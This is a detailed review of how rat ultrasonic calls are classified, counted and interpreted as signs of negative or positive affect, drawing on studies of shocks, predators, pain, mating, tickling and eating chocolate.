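| Flat–trill combination | Trill with a plain stretch of at least 10 milliseconds at one or both ends |
| Trill with jumps | Trill with one or more pieces at a higher pitch |
| Inverted U | Rise and then fall, each of at least 5 kHz |
| Complex | Two or more changes of direction, each of at least 3 kHz |
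| Composite | Any other combination of types |

The borders between call types are somewhat arbitrary. A 40-millisecond call that climbs steadily from 50 to 56 kHz has a slope of 0.15 kHz per millisecond and counts as flat. If it climbs to 60 kHz, the slope is 0.25 and the call counts as an upward ramp. Even trills have no single definition. Murata and colleagues required at least three cycles, so if each cycle lasts 15 milliseconds, a trill shorter than about 45 milliseconds would not count.

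People can apply the 14 types consistently if they have trained together. In Wright, Gourdon and Clarke's laboratory, the main experimenter and a trained student gave the same label to 96% of 500 calls. Another laboratory might still sort the same calls differently. Burke and colleagues used the same types but had a different person sort the calls in each of their two analyses, so a difference between the analyses could partly reflect who sorted the calls.

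Sorting calls is harder for programs than detecting them. When Scott and colleagues trained DeepSqueak and VocalMat on the same 498 calls, using a slightly simplified version of the 14 types, DeepSqueak labelled 33% of the test calls correctly and VocalMat 56%. Further training raised VocalMat's accuracy to 71% on new recordings. Adding artificial examples, made by distorting pictures of real calls, raised it to 83%. A label counted as correct if it matched a human rater's, so the program also learned any habits that rater had.

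Most of these distinctions add little when reading valence. The most useful is between 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls, followed by flat versus frequency-modulated calls, and then trills versus calls with jumps, which are more closely tied to fast running. Whether a call ramps up or down has no established link to affect, and Scott and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know whether rats hear all these types as different. A practical compromise is to count four groups (22-kHz calls, flat calls, trills, and other frequency-modulated calls) and list separately any calls that fit none of them.

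Sorting calls by pitch alone, with a cut-off at 32 kHz, can give quite different results from sorting them by pitch, length and shape together.

| Call | Pitch alone | Pitch, length and shape |
|---|---|---|
| 24 kHz, 900 ms, level | 22-kHz call: negative | 22-kHz call: negative |
| 44 kHz, 800 ms, level | 50-kHz call: positive | Too long for a 50-kHz call; resembles the long calls rats give after shocks |
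| 55 kHz, 40 ms, level | 50-kHz call: positive | Flat 50-kHz call: weak evidence either way |

If the calls are sorted by pitch alone, the rat seems to be in a good state more often than a bad one. When length and shape are also considered, the recording has no clear sign of a good state and two calls that suggest a bad one. Using more call types wouldn't necessarily fix this. Wright, Gourdon and Clarke's definition of a flat call has no maximum length, so it would include the 800-millisecond call at 44 kHz.

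### Assigning calls to a rat

Rats call more in company, so many researchers record them in pairs, but then they have to work out which rat called. One microphone is often not enough to tell. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* reports this problem in mice and argues that most calls during a reunion came from the mouse that had been isolated, because group-housed females seldom call. That is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about the behaviour being measured.

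Researchers can work out which animal called by comparing loudness at two microphones. *Developmental trajectories of vocal behaviors in common marmosets* assigned a call to the infant or its parents only when the difference in loudness passed a threshold. The method should work for rats on either side of a partition, such as the pairs that Scott and colleagues recorded with a microphone in each chamber. It will work less well when two rats wrestle, because each microphone is then about equally far from both rats.

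If researchers can't tell which rat is calling, they should report results for the pair. Wright, Gourdon and Clarke divided each pair's total by two, which gives an average per rat but can hide differences between the two. A pair that made sixty calls would average thirty per rat even if one rat made all of them. During play, such a difference could mean that only one rat was a willing partner.

### Errors that change the verdict on affect

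Noise is most misleading when it changes with the treatment. Suppose a rat makes 100 calls both before and after a drug, and the program finds 90 of them each time. The program also mistakes 20 footsteps for calls before the drug and 110 footsteps afterwards, because the rat runs more. The count rises from 110 to 200, although the rat made the same number of calls. If nobody checks the detections, the drug will seem to have produced a strong positive state.

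Missed calls cause a similar problem if the program misses some types more than others. With 50 trills and 50 flat calls, a program that finds 60% of the trills and 96% of the flat calls reports 30 and 48, so trills appear to be 38% of the calls instead of half. Programs can also join several calls into one. Netser and colleagues saw this in about 10% of DeepSqueak's detections of mouse calls, and USVSEG has done the same with rat calls. Joining lowers the count and can make three flat calls at different pitches look like one call with jumps.

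Pooling call types can hide a change in how often a rat makes each type. If a rat makes 40 trills and 10 flat calls one day, then 10 trills and 40 flat calls the next, the total is 50 on both days even though trills have fallen by three quarters.

A further error is to treat calls from the same rat as independent evidence. Rats differ a lot in how often and how they call, so 800 calls from one rat tell us much less than one call from each of 800 rats. If N is the total number of calls, m the number per rat, and r the share of the variation that lies between rats, then a comparison of separate groups of rats has about as much evidence as

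N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent calls. Ten rats with 800 calls each give 8,000 calls. If only 10% of the variation lies between rats, these are worth about 8,000/80.9, or 99 independent calls. A test that uses all 8,000 will find "significant" differences between groups that merely happen to contain different rats. Murata and colleagues first compared 7,909 individual calls from ten pairs and then repeated the analysis with the pair as the unit, which is the result to look at.

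## Low calls under threat and in pain, and where the link fails

Rats give 22-kHz calls when a predator is near, after electric shocks, when a stronger rat threatens them and during drug withdrawal. A rat would work to escape any of these, which supports reading the call as a sign of negative affect. However, pain alone triggers the calls much less reliably, and males also give long runs of them after mating.

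### Predators, shocks and stronger rats

In one experiment, groups of three male and two female rats had a burrow system with an open area. When a cat appeared in the open area, the rats fled into the burrows and called at 18 to 24 kHz while it was there and for 30 minutes after it had gone. A stuffed toy cat had no comparable effect. Single rats hardly called when they met the cat in an open area of similar size, and single rats with a chamber to hide in didn't call at all. A rat alone with a cat is presumably at least as frightened as one with four companions, so call counts would wrongly suggest that the single rats were less frightened.

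The smell of a predator is a weaker trigger. Fox urine, lion urine and a synthetic predator odour all made rats behave defensively, but only a few rats called, and only in response to the urine.

Electric shocks make more rats call. In *Sex Differences in Behavior and Learning Abilities in Adult Rats*, no rats called in the three minutes before training, but 11 of 21 males and 5 of 9 females gave aversive calls while learning to avoid a shock. Baker and colleagues describe work from 1986 in which rats kept calling for several minutes after a shock, so the calls probably accompany fear of another shock, or lingering distress, more than the shock itself. Laine and colleagues found that calling increased with shock strength only in males, so more calling does not always mean a stronger shock.

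Experiments on defeat by another male give clearer evidence that rats call in anticipation. Corrigan and Flannelly published a series of these in 1979, which Baker and colleagues describe in detail. The experimenters shut an aggressive male in a small mesh cage inside his home cage, put another male in the home cage, and listened for calls for five minutes. Then they let the aggressor out to attack, shut him away again and listened for another five minutes. They repeated this four times a day with ten rats. By the third day, nine of the ten were reliably calling in the first five minutes, before the aggressor was let out. Of ten control rats, which met a confined aggressor but were never attacked, only one began to call reliably in that period within the week.

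The defeated rats called about as much near an aggressor they had never met, but very little in a clean, empty cage. In a further experiment, six rats called often when an aggressor was moving about behind the mesh, very little when it was anaesthetised or immobilised, and not at all when its cage was empty. The rats were therefore responding to the prospect of an attack, and the smell of the place was not enough by itself. Rats with more wounds tended to call more. This hints that the calls reflect how bad the experience was, although a more reactive rat might both call more and provoke more bites.

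Lore, Flannelly and Farina saw a similar pattern in a 1976 study, which Baker and colleagues also summarize. Nine rats each intruded on two different residents, about a week apart. No resident attacked on the second visit, yet the intruders called about three times as often as on the first and spent about nine times as long calling. An estimate of fighting based on the calls would have ranked the two visits in the wrong order. The calls make more sense as a sign of how much danger the intruder expected.

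Rats also give long, low calls while withdrawing from drugs. Much of the disturbance then comes from the rat's own body, which suggests that the calls don't require an outside danger. But startling sounds can evoke calls at about 19 to 21 kHz in rats that have had no drug, and a rat in withdrawal may be easier to frighten. Studying calls during withdrawal therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of feeling bad from the effect of feeling threatened.

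### Alarm call or sign of a bad state?

Many researchers describe the 22-kHz call as an alarm call, meaning that it evolved to warn other rats. *Communication of adult rats by ultrasonic vocalization* treats it as a defence against predators and argues that ultrasound makes a calling rat harder for them to detect. Objects readily reflect and absorb ultrasound, so it does not travel far, and neighbours in a burrow may hear a call that a more distant predator would miss. The cat experiment fits this account well, since the rats called in groups but hardly at all when alone.

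If the call is a warning, a rat should call more when there is another rat to warn. Wöhr and Schwarting (2008), in *Ultrasonic calling during fear conditioning in the rat*, tested this and found no evidence that an audience affects calling. Barfield and Geyer (1972) reported in *Sexual Behavior* that solitary males also give 22-kHz calls after a brief shock or rough handling. Baker and colleagues cite a 1977 report of such calls from rats housed alone and out of earshot of others.

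The two sets of results may be compatible. Karwicka, Wiatrowska and colleagues (2021), in *Relaying Aversive Ultrasonic Alarm Calls Depends on Previous Experience*, note that rats call only if calling is likely to do more good than harm. A lone rat facing a cat has nobody to warn and might give itself away by calling. In a shock chamber, no predator can overhear, so calling does the rat little harm even if nobody benefits.

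An alarm call can still be a sign of negative affect, because a frightened rat may be more likely to give a warning. But the presence of other rats, or the risk of being overheard, could change the number of calls without changing the rat's state. Call counts are therefore hard to compare unless the rats had the same company and the same chance to hide.

### Short 22-kHz calls

Some calls have the pitch of a 22-kHz call but last well under 300 milliseconds. Researchers call these short 22-kHz calls, though they disagree about the cut-off. With a cut-off of 300 milliseconds, short calls made up 8.8% of all calls from the 46 rats that Olszyński and colleagues shocked ten times.

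Karwicka and colleagues studied what triggers short low calls, defined as those under 100 milliseconds, in 20 pairs of male rats. In 16 of the pairs, one rat received ten foot shocks while its cagemate watched through a perforated screen. For half of these pairs, a 19-second tone came before each shock. Short calls were common in the pairs that heard the tone and almost absent in the pairs that did not. Ordinary long calls were common in both groups.

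Karwicka and colleagues interpret short calls as expressing distress inside the rat, and long calls as responding to a threat outside it. The tone let the rats anticipate each shock, which would have raised their distress, but it was also an outside sign of danger, so the result does not separate the two explanations very well. The calls may also have been short simply because the rats breathed faster, since a call cannot outlast a breath. Karwicka and colleagues link short calls to rapid breathing, and rapid breathing to panic, but they recorded only sound and video and had just four pairs in each shocked group. It seems reasonable to count short calls separately and to treat them as a negative sign when they occur alongside long ones, but the evidence does not show that they express a particular kind of distress.

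### Pain

Pain and threat usually occur together in these experiments, because a rat that has just been shocked has good reason to expect another shock. Threat alone can trigger low calls, since the defeated rats called before they were attacked. It is harder to tell whether pain alone can.

In the von Frey test, an experimenter presses fine filaments against a rat's paw with increasing force until the rat pulls the paw away. *Sex Differences in Behavior and Learning Abilities in Adult Rats* reports that only 2 of 24 males and none of the females gave aversive calls during this test, whereas about half of the rats called while learning to avoid shocks. The two males started calling in the second and fourth minutes and continued until the end, which looks more like a response to the whole situation than to each prod. However, a rat ends the prod by moving its paw, so the prod probably hurts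 much less than a shock.

Rats may respond to a tail pinch by hissing, which people can hear. According to Baker and colleagues, Berg and Baenninger pinched the tails of eight male rats for 30 seconds at a time in 1973. The rats hissed on 72% of trials when paired with another rat but on only 7.7% when alone. The pinch was the same each time, so the difference came from the other rat's presence, and a rat's silence when alone is very little guide to how much the pinch hurt. Hissing also has strong components near 20 and 26 kHz, which a bat detector tuned to about 22 kHz might pick up and a researcher could mistake for ultrasonic calls.

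Persistent pain, such as pain from inflammation or nerve damage, matters more for welfare. Wallace, Norbury and Rice reported in 2005 that ultrasonic calling by rodents did not follow other behavioural signs of persistent pain. This is to be expected if the 22-kHz call serves mainly as a defence against threats, because a rat gains little by warning its companions about its own pain.

Silence is therefore very weak evidence that a rat is free of pain. Start from an even chance, as with the silent rats after shocks, and suppose that males in pain call as rarely as those in the von Frey test and that males without pain never call. The probability that a silent male is in pain is then

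(22/24) / (1 + 22/24) ≈ 48%

so hearing nothing has lowered it by only two percentage points.

A drop in calling after treatment is also ambiguous. Beta-endorphin, an opioid the body makes, reduces calling after a shock, but so do diazepam and chlorpromazine, which are not painkillers. The rat may call less because it is less afraid or more sedated. 22-kHz calls during a painful procedure are evidence that the rat's state is bad, but other evidence is needed to tell whether pain or fear is responsible.

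### Calls after ejaculation

Barfield and Geyer found the clearest exception to the link between low calls and distress while listening to mating rats with a bat detector. They tested 11 males, some old, some young and some without sexual experience. All 11 gave 22-kHz calls after ejaculating, and none did so at any other stage of mating. The calls lasted one to three seconds, with gaps of about a quarter of a second, or about 27 calls a minute at two seconds per call. Someone scoring only the sound could easily conclude that the rat was afraid.

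The males called during the refractory period, the pause before a male can mate again, and usually stopped about three quarters of the way through it. Barfield and Geyer suggested that the calls discourage contact while the male is unable to mate. They had heard similar calls from defeated males and from females resisting persistent males, both of which have reason to avoid contact. The timing also fits, because in earlier work by others, electric shocks could make males resume mating sooner but could not shorten the pause to less than about 75% of its normal length.

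Baker and colleagues report that later studies found no clear relation between the male's calls and what the female did during the pause. Males also kept calling after Barfield and Geyer removed the female. These findings don't rule out a state of withdrawal in the male, but they weaken the claim that the calls work by keeping the female away.

*Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* gives a different explanation, describing the calls as a possible sign of "de-arousal" or of a cut-off in sexual motivation. The males mostly lie still, and *The ultrasonic postejaculatory vocalization and postejaculatory refractory period of the male rat* reports slow, sleep-like brain waves while they call. Electric shock could prompt them to mate only after the calling had stopped.

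This explains the timing well but does not show whether the feeling is positive or negative. Barfield and Geyer pointed out that rats also move little in the other situations in which they give 22-kHz calls. A frozen rat presumably feels very different from a resting one, but both are still enough to breathe out slowly for a second or more. The call may depend partly on stillness, just as 50-kHz calls depend partly on fast sniffing, and that would make the other evidence harder to interpret. Stillness cannot be the whole explanation, since rats spend much of their time resting in silence.

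More recent work treats the state after ejaculation as pleasant. *Modulation of 22-khz postejaculatory vocalizations by conditioning to new place* (2016) notes that ejaculation is rewarding in conditioned place preference tests, and proposes that the calls express a positive state. Males gave them only in a familiar place, and the smell of unfamiliar males suppressed them. *A Protocol for the Non-invasive Method of Ultrasound Separation* reports that anxiety inhibits these calls and interprets them as a sign of relaxation.

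The effect of anxiety is good evidence that these calls don't express fear, because fear should increase them. It is weaker evidence that they express pleasure. A place preference shows that the male values the experience as a whole, including the mating, but the minutes he spends lying still afterwards could be pleasant, neutral or mildly unpleasant. *The Sexual Motivation of Male Rats as a Tool in Animal Models* reports that males call for longer when a female is present, so relaxation is also unlikely to be the only influence.

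Frustration would explain some 22-kHz calls during mating better than contentment. *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* reports that males also make these calls before ejaculation, particularly if the female is unreceptive or an attempt to mount fails.

Researchers cannot yet rely on sound to distinguish the calls male rats make after ejaculation from alarm calls, because descriptions of the former conflict. *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* describes them as highly frequency-modulated, while *The Sexual Motivation of Male Rats as a Tool in Animal Models* describes them as extremely flat most of the time. Until researchers settle this, they need video to tell when a male has ejaculated, and should count the calls that follow separately from other 22-kHz calls.

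### Long calls near 44 kHz

Rats make low calls after ejaculation without being in an obviously bad state. The opposite problem occurs when some rats make high calls, known as 44-kHz calls, after repeated shocks, a plainly bad situation. Olszyński and colleagues defined 44-kHz calls as those above 32 kHz that last more than 150 milliseconds. These made up 7.5% of the calls in their fear-conditioning experiments (10,445 of 140,149).

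The 44-kHz calls became common only as the shocks continued. In the 46 rats that received ten shocks, they made up 1.2% of all calls after the first shock, 8.8% after the fifth, 19.4% after the ninth and 15.5% after the tenth. Every rat that made 44-kHz calls also made ordinary 22-kHz calls, and in some rats the 44-kHz calls gradually replaced the 22-kHz ones.

Over the whole session, true 50-kHz calls made up 5.6% of the total and 44-kHz calls 15.5%. A cut-off at 32 kHz would therefore have classed 21.1% of the calls as positive, nearly four times the correct share. For individual rats the error could be far worse. In three of them, at least one interval between shocks consisted almost entirely of 44-kHz calls:

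| 44-kHz calls | All calls in the interval | Share that a pitch cut-off would class as positive, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 142 | 99% |
| 222 | 231 | 96% |
| 263 | 265 | 99% |

A researcher relying on pitch would have concluded that these rats went from distress to something like play partway through a series of painful shocks.

Their behaviour makes that very hard to believe. The 21 rats with suitable stretches of recording froze for about 50% of the time when giving only 44-kHz calls and 40% when giving only 22-kHz calls, compared with 9% before the first shock. The difference between the two kinds of call could easily be due to chance, but the increase from before the shocks was clear for both.

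Olszyński and colleagues suggest that repeated shocks raised the rats' arousal while the valence stayed negative, and that pitch rose with arousal. Ordinary 22-kHz calls also rose in pitch during the session, from 24.5 to 27.9 kHz on average. A reviewer of the first version, *Rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, objected that fatigue or the passage of time could explain the change. Olszyński and colleagues replied in the final version that 44-kHz calls stayed loud while 22-kHz calls faded, and that higher calls take more muscular effort. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about fatigue, but time spent in the chamber might still have contributed to the change.

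The reviewers also doubted that these calls were a new type. Olszyński and colleagues had used a computer program to group calls by pitch and length, and it put 44-kHz calls in a separate group. One reviewer called this circular, because pitch and length already defined the calls. The researchers replied that the same two features define every other type, yet the program singled out only the 44-kHz calls. The reply is reasonable, but the groups were not well separated, scoring 0.198 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

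The reviewer also suggested that the mechanics of the larynx might produce the gap between low and high calls. When rats switched from 22-kHz to 44-kHz calls, the pitch rose by a factor of about 1.5. This fits the whistle formula of Håkansson and colleagues, in which changing n from 2 to 3 would raise the pitch by a factor of 1.5 if the air jet stayed the same. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, a small change in the rat's throat could move an alarm call into the range of play calls.

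For judging affect, whether other laboratories find these calls matters more than whether they are a separate type. The reviewers noted that researchers had already described long, high calls of steady pitch, including in 2005 after stronger shocks. *Amplitude modulation pattern of rat distress vocalisations during fear conditioning* (2023) also reports them late in a session of ten shocks. The main gap is that Olszyński and colleagues tested only males, which the reviewers criticized and the final title makes clear.

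Another reviewer asked whether Olszyński and colleagues had counted these calls as 50-kHz calls in their earlier papers, which put everything above 32 kHz in that category. The same question applies to any study that used repeated shocks and sorted calls by pitch. Other studies left out the band between the two standard types, so these calls would have been missing from their results. Adding a length limit is an easy fix. When Olszyński and colleagues checked their definition against the spectrograms, it had misassigned only 308 calls, or 0.2%.

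## High calls in play, tickling and reward, and where the link fails

Young rats give 50-kHz calls when they play, when they expect to play and when a person tickles them. Adults also give these calls around food. Rats will usually work for play, tickling and food, which supports reading the calls as a sign of positive feeling. But rats also give 50-kHz calls in fights and after losing a companion, and they may call less once a favourite food arrives than while they wait for it.

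### Play

In 1998 Knutson and colleagues found that young rats called while expecting play, even with a screen between them. According to Wöhr (2017), in *Ultrasonic communication in rats*, the same work found that rats that had lived alone for about two weeks played and called more than rats housed in groups, and that calling was associated with the moves that start a bout of play, such as touching the partner's back. *Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model* reports that rats call more during play than during other social contact, so company alone does not explain the calls. Excitement might still explain them, since play is more vigorous than sniffing or grooming.

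### Tickling

Tickling imitates this play. Panksepp and Burgdorf (2010), in *Laughing Rats*, a reprint of their 1999 chapter, compared tickling on different parts of the body in 31 young rats. Tickling toward the front of the back produced more calls than tickling toward the rear. Whole-body tickling, with the rat repeatedly pinned on its back, produced the most. Gentle touch did not set off vigorous calling, and holding a rat by the scruff or tail strongly suppressed it.

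The whole-body version became the standard method. The 2017 systematic review *Rat tickling* found that 26 of 56 experiments used it. For two minutes, the experimenter alternates 15 seconds of rest with 15 seconds of tickling on the nape and belly, and repeats the session on three to five days.

The review recommends bedding in the test cage, because rats tickled on a bare floor call less.

Rats soon start to call before the tickling begins. Panksepp and Burgdorf dipped a hand in coffee grounds to give it a distinctive smell, followed each of six rats around the cage with it for 15 seconds, and then tickled the rat for 15 seconds. Within five rounds, the rats were calling more and more at the hand alone. A second group got the same exposure to the hand and the same tickling, but with a 15-second gap in between. These rats also called more than untickled controls, but their calling did not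 rise steadily from round to round. Part of the increase in the first group was therefore learned expectation, and part was a general excitability that persists after tickling.

Another experiment is relevant to whether the calls reflect only arousal. Panksepp and Burgdorf tickled ten rats in dim and bright light, with and without cat fur in the bedding. Bright light reduced calling, and the smell of cat reduced it even more. A rat that smells a cat is presumably highly aroused, so if the calls simply followed arousal, they should have increased. But fear also makes rats keep still, and rats that keep still make few 50-kHz calls simply because of how they breathe.

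#### What the systematic review found

In the review's most consistent result, tickled rats gave more 50-kHz calls than controls in 15 of 16 controlled experiments. In the exception, the experimenters tickled the rats straight after an injection.

Of the six experiments that counted 22-kHz calls, two found fewer in tickled rats, three found no difference and one found more. The two that found fewer compared tickling with light touch, which rats tend to dislike. The light touch may have put the controls in a worse state than usual, so the difference does not necessarily mean that tickling prevented distress. In the experiment that found more, the extra calls came only from rats first tickled as adults, and all the rats had just had an injection.

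The tickling method also affects how many 22-kHz calls rats make. The standard method typically produces ten or fewer per minute of tickling. Some laboratories use ten-minute sessions with a wider mix of touches, and one study of this kind recorded an average of 227 calls. If those calls came from a single session with seven minutes of active tickling, the rate was about 32 per minute. The rats in that study were adults, so their age may explain some of the difference.

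The quality of the experiments is a bigger concern than their number. In 24 of the 56, the researchers did not report assigning rats to groups at random, and they kept the experimenters unaware of the treatment in only four. Blinding the person who tickles the rats is hard, but someone else can count the calls without knowing which rats were tickled. Researchers reported blind scoring of any outcome in only half of the experiments. An effect found in 15 of 16 experiments is unlikely to be false, but it could well be smaller than reported.

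#### Age and housing

Very young rats call the most. Panksepp and Burgdorf compared six males aged 17 days with six aged seven to nine months. During tickling, the young rats averaged 48.3 calls per 15 seconds and the older ones 15.1. Between bouts, they averaged 22.6 and 0.7. Puberty made little difference, as rats called about equally at 44 and 58 days old. However, some rats over two months old seriously resisted the tickling. A low count from an adult therefore can't be compared with a typical count from a juvenile.

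Rats housed alone generally call more when tickled than rats housed in groups, although Panksepp and Burgdorf found only a slight difference at 44 days and no reliable difference at 58. Tickling may be more rewarding to a rat that has no one to play with. That would fit the view that the calls express positive feeling, but it also means a high count can come from a rat whose daily life is poor. One experiment found no difference between rats housed alone and group-housed rats tickled together in their home cage. More than half of the experiments in the review housed all their rats singly, so their call rates may be too high to use as a standard for rats that live with others.

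### Do rats laugh?

Panksepp and Burgdorf proposed that the calls are a primitive form of laughter. *Nature* rejected their report in 1997 after one reviewer supported it and another objected to the methods. Their argument relies on similarities between rats and children. Both are more ticklish in some places than others, both soon respond to a hand that is about to tickle them, and the young rats that called most during tickling also tended to play most. The correlation between calling and play was about 0.5, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in calling unexplained, and it had disappeared by the time the rats were 58 days old. Their 2003 review, *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy*, extends the list to a dozen reasons.

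These similarities are weak evidence that laughter and the calls have a common origin. Play could have produced similar signals separately in rodents and primates, and Panksepp and Burgdorf accept that the calls may be a social signal found only in rodents. Even so, they conclude that "Rats do laugh" and suspect that rats experience joy much as we do. That inference about experience goes well beyond the experiments, which show what makes rats call.

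If the calls closely resembled human laughter, they would be a less reliable measure of positive feeling, because people laugh when tickled hard whether or not they like it. Bombail, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Crying With Laughter*, point out that people who call themselves extremely ticklish usually dislike being tickled, and that nobody yet knows whether pinning can force calls out of a rat in the same way. Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, conclude from a choice test that the calls reflect how much each rat likes the tickling, and that they may therefore be less like human laughter than Panksepp and Burgdorf supposed.

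Panksepp and Burgdorf noted that some brain disorders make people laugh when they are not amused, and that the laughter distresses them. They therefore suggested that the calls a rat makes while expecting to be tickled are a better guide to joy than those it makes during tickling. This is sensible because the hand has not yet touched the rat hard enough to force a response, but the rat may still be calling out of general excitement.

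### Rats that dislike tickling

Bombail and colleagues argue that the standard tickling method involves too much pinning. Two young rats at play pin each other less than twice a minute on average, while Panksepp and Burgdorf pinned their rats 16 to 24 times per minute of tickling. A rat at play usually rolls onto its back by choice, as a defence, but a tickled rat has no choice. Rats also call more while pinning a partner than while being pinned, which suggests that the rat on top enjoys it more.

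In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the experimenter chased, wrestled and tickled each rat according to how it responded. Calls rose from an average of 83 per minute in the first session to 233 in the fifth. A laboratory using the standard method recorded about 90 per minute in its fourth session. These were different rats in different laboratories, so the comparison does not prove that pinning caused the difference, but the gap is large enough to justify a direct test.

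Rats that dislike tickling are a problem for the measure only if they make 50-kHz calls anyway, and observations so far suggest that they mostly do not. Panksepp and Burgdorf noticed that a minority of rats, especially those that called least, showed both approach and avoidance, and the rare rat that seemed anxious always stopped calling. These were impressions, not measurements, but breeding experiments point the same way. Wöhr describes a programme that bred rats for high or low rates of 50-kHz calls during tickling. By the fourth generation, the high-calling line called more than the other lines. Its rats made no 22-kHz calls, while the low-calling and randomly bred lines made a substantial number.

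The breeding results also mean that some rats inherit a tendency to call, so a rat that makes few high calls may be naturally quiet, unhappy, or both. Also counting 22-kHz calls helps to tell these possibilities apart.

### Calls during a meal

Eating is a useful comparison with tickling because it is rewarding but not vigorous. If 50-kHz calls were only a by-product of excited movement, a rat should hardly call while it sits and eats.

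Champeil-Potokar, Kreichati and colleagues (2023), in *Rats chirp with their mouth full*, recorded 16 male rats after a 17-hour fast. For ten minutes each rat could smell but not eat food pellets inside a tea ball, and for the next ten minutes it could eat. The rats gave 778 calls while waiting and 652 while they had food. The researchers do not treat this as a real change in number because the rats differed so much from one another.

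In this experiment, the type of call changed between waiting and eating, which a total count would not have shown. Calls at 50 kHz or above fell from 43% of the total to 17%, while calls between 35 and 45 kHz rose from 31% to 63%. Flat calls became more common, and calls with several jumps became rarer. The sound of breaking pellets did not explain the change, because some of the flat calls began before a crunch and ended after it, and breaking pellets by hand produced only a sharp crack.

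#### The chocolate experiment

Murata and colleagues asked whether rats call differently when the food is especially good. They used pairs of male rats that had already tasted chocolate and were not hungry. They recorded each pair for ten minutes without food, then for another ten minutes after putting in a jar of 20 M&M's.

Over three sessions, ten pairs of rats made 5,893 calls before the chocolate arrived and 2,016 afterwards. Calling fell by about two thirds when the rats got something they liked. If the number of 50-kHz calls directly measured pleasure, this drop would mean that the chocolate made the rats feel worse.

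A better explanation is that the rats had learned to expect chocolate and called in anticipation. In earlier sessions without chocolate they had called little in either period, and once chocolate sessions began, calling rose in both. The fall in calling after delivery may not mean that waiting feels better than eating, because the rats sat still to eat, and rats sniff and call less when they are still. Murata and colleagues also mention frustration during the wait, and relief when it ends, as possible influences on the calls.

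As in the fasting study, the calls became lower in pitch once the rats had food, and in this experiment they also became longer. Many were flat calls at around 40 kHz. Others rose and then fell in pitch, and Murata and colleagues call these 40-kHz inverted-U calls. Despite their name, they are a kind of 50-kHz call, and they are unrelated to the isolation calls of pups or the long 44-kHz calls that rats give after repeated shocks.

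#### What the classifier adds

Murata and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on all 7,909 calls from the chocolate sessions to find out which calls were typical of eating. The model converted a weighted sum of 11 measurements of each call into a score between 0 and 1. It labelled calls scoring above 0.5 "post" (after the chocolate arrived) and those scoring below 0.5 "pre".

The program labelled 82.5% of the calls correctly. Murata and colleagues also trained a version on shuffled data, in which they had assigned the labels at random, so there was no pattern to learn. This version labelled every call "pre", and its reported accuracy was 83.1%, slightly higher than that of the real one.

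Accuracy is misleading here because most of the calls came before the chocolate, so a program can score well by always giving the more common answer. On the published counts, that strategy should be right for 5,893 of 7,909 calls, or 74.5%, but the paper reports 83.1% and does not explain the difference. The real program scored eight percentage points above 74.5% but no higher than 83.1%, so whether it beat the baseline depends on which figure is correct.

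A fairer measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of "post" calls that the program labels correctly against the share of "pre" calls that it wrongly labels "post", as the cut-off moves from 1 down to 0. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen "post" call a higher score than a randomly chosen "pre" call. It is 0.5 for a program that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Always answering "pre" doesn't raise the AUC, because every call then gets much the same score.

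The real program had an AUC of 0.78 and the shuffled version 0.51. Given one call from each period, the real program put them in the right order about 78 times in 100, and the shuffled version about 51. The calls from the two periods differed, but not by enough for the program to label a single call reliably.

Tonality, which describes how far a call stands out from background noise, was one of the two measurements with the most weight. Rats make less noise with their feet when they sit and eat, so the program was probably detecting, in part, that the rats were still. Murata and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat tonality as a sign of affect. They also tried the program on 11 new pairs that got chocolate and 11 that got an empty jar. It labelled few of the empty-jar pairs' calls "post", so it had not simply learned how calls change as a session goes on.

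#### Bites, chow and naloxone

People also sorted every call by eye, so the link between the inverted-U call and eating does not depend on the program. For each call, they then used the video to measure how long it had been since either rat last bit or chewed chocolate. The table shows the share of calls that came within one second after a bite or chew.

| Type of call | First 10 pairs | 11 new pairs |
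|---|---|---|
| 40-kHz inverted-U | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| 40-kHz flat | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| All others | 49.0% | 39.6% |

Both 40-kHz call types are clearly tied to eating. But the microphone recordings did not show which of the two rats was calling, so some of the calls may have come from a rat watching its cage mate eat.

To separate the effect of chocolate from that of eating, Murata and colleagues compared it with ordinary chow in eight further pairs of rats. Each pair had one two-hour session with each food and ate about the same amount of both. The rats made similar numbers of flat calls with the two foods but more inverted-U calls with chocolate (p = 0.009). If the food made no difference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 9 of 1,000 such experiments. In a separate test, 15 of the 16 rats preferred the chocolate.

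This is the best evidence in the study that a call can reflect how much a rat likes its food, because the company, the cage and the amount eaten were the same and only one type of call changed. But chocolate is softer than chow and melts, so rats chew it differently, and the different mouth and throat movements might turn a flat call into an inverted U. Testing a soft food that rats do not much like would help separate the two explanations.

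The last experiment used naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The brain's own opioids contribute to the pleasure of eating, and blocking them reduces the tongue movements rats make in response to sweet tastes. Eleven pairs had chocolate sessions after an injection of naloxone (5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight) and after an injection of salt water, in varying order.

Naloxone did not delay the first bite (p = 0.33), but the rats ate much less chocolate (p < 0.0001). They also gave fewer calls of every kind after the chocolate arrived. To allow for the smaller meals, Murata and colleagues divided the number of calls by the grams eaten:

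| Type of call | p value, number of calls | p value, calls per gram eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 40-kHz inverted-U | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 40-kHz flat | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| All others | 0.012 | 0.10 |

Only the fall in inverted-U calls held up after this correction. Its test statistic (−36) and p value (0.008) together imply that eight pairs made fewer of these calls with naloxone and the other three showed no difference between the two injections. The p value does not show how large the fall was.

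The result fits the idea that inverted-U calls reflect enjoyment, but it does not show that naloxone affected these calls specifically. Flat calls per gram may also have fallen, but eleven pairs were too few to establish this. Naloxone also reduced calling before the chocolate arrived (p = 0.004), so it had a broader effect on calling or on anticipation. Murata and colleagues could not rule out effects on targets other than opioid receptors, because the dose was relatively high.

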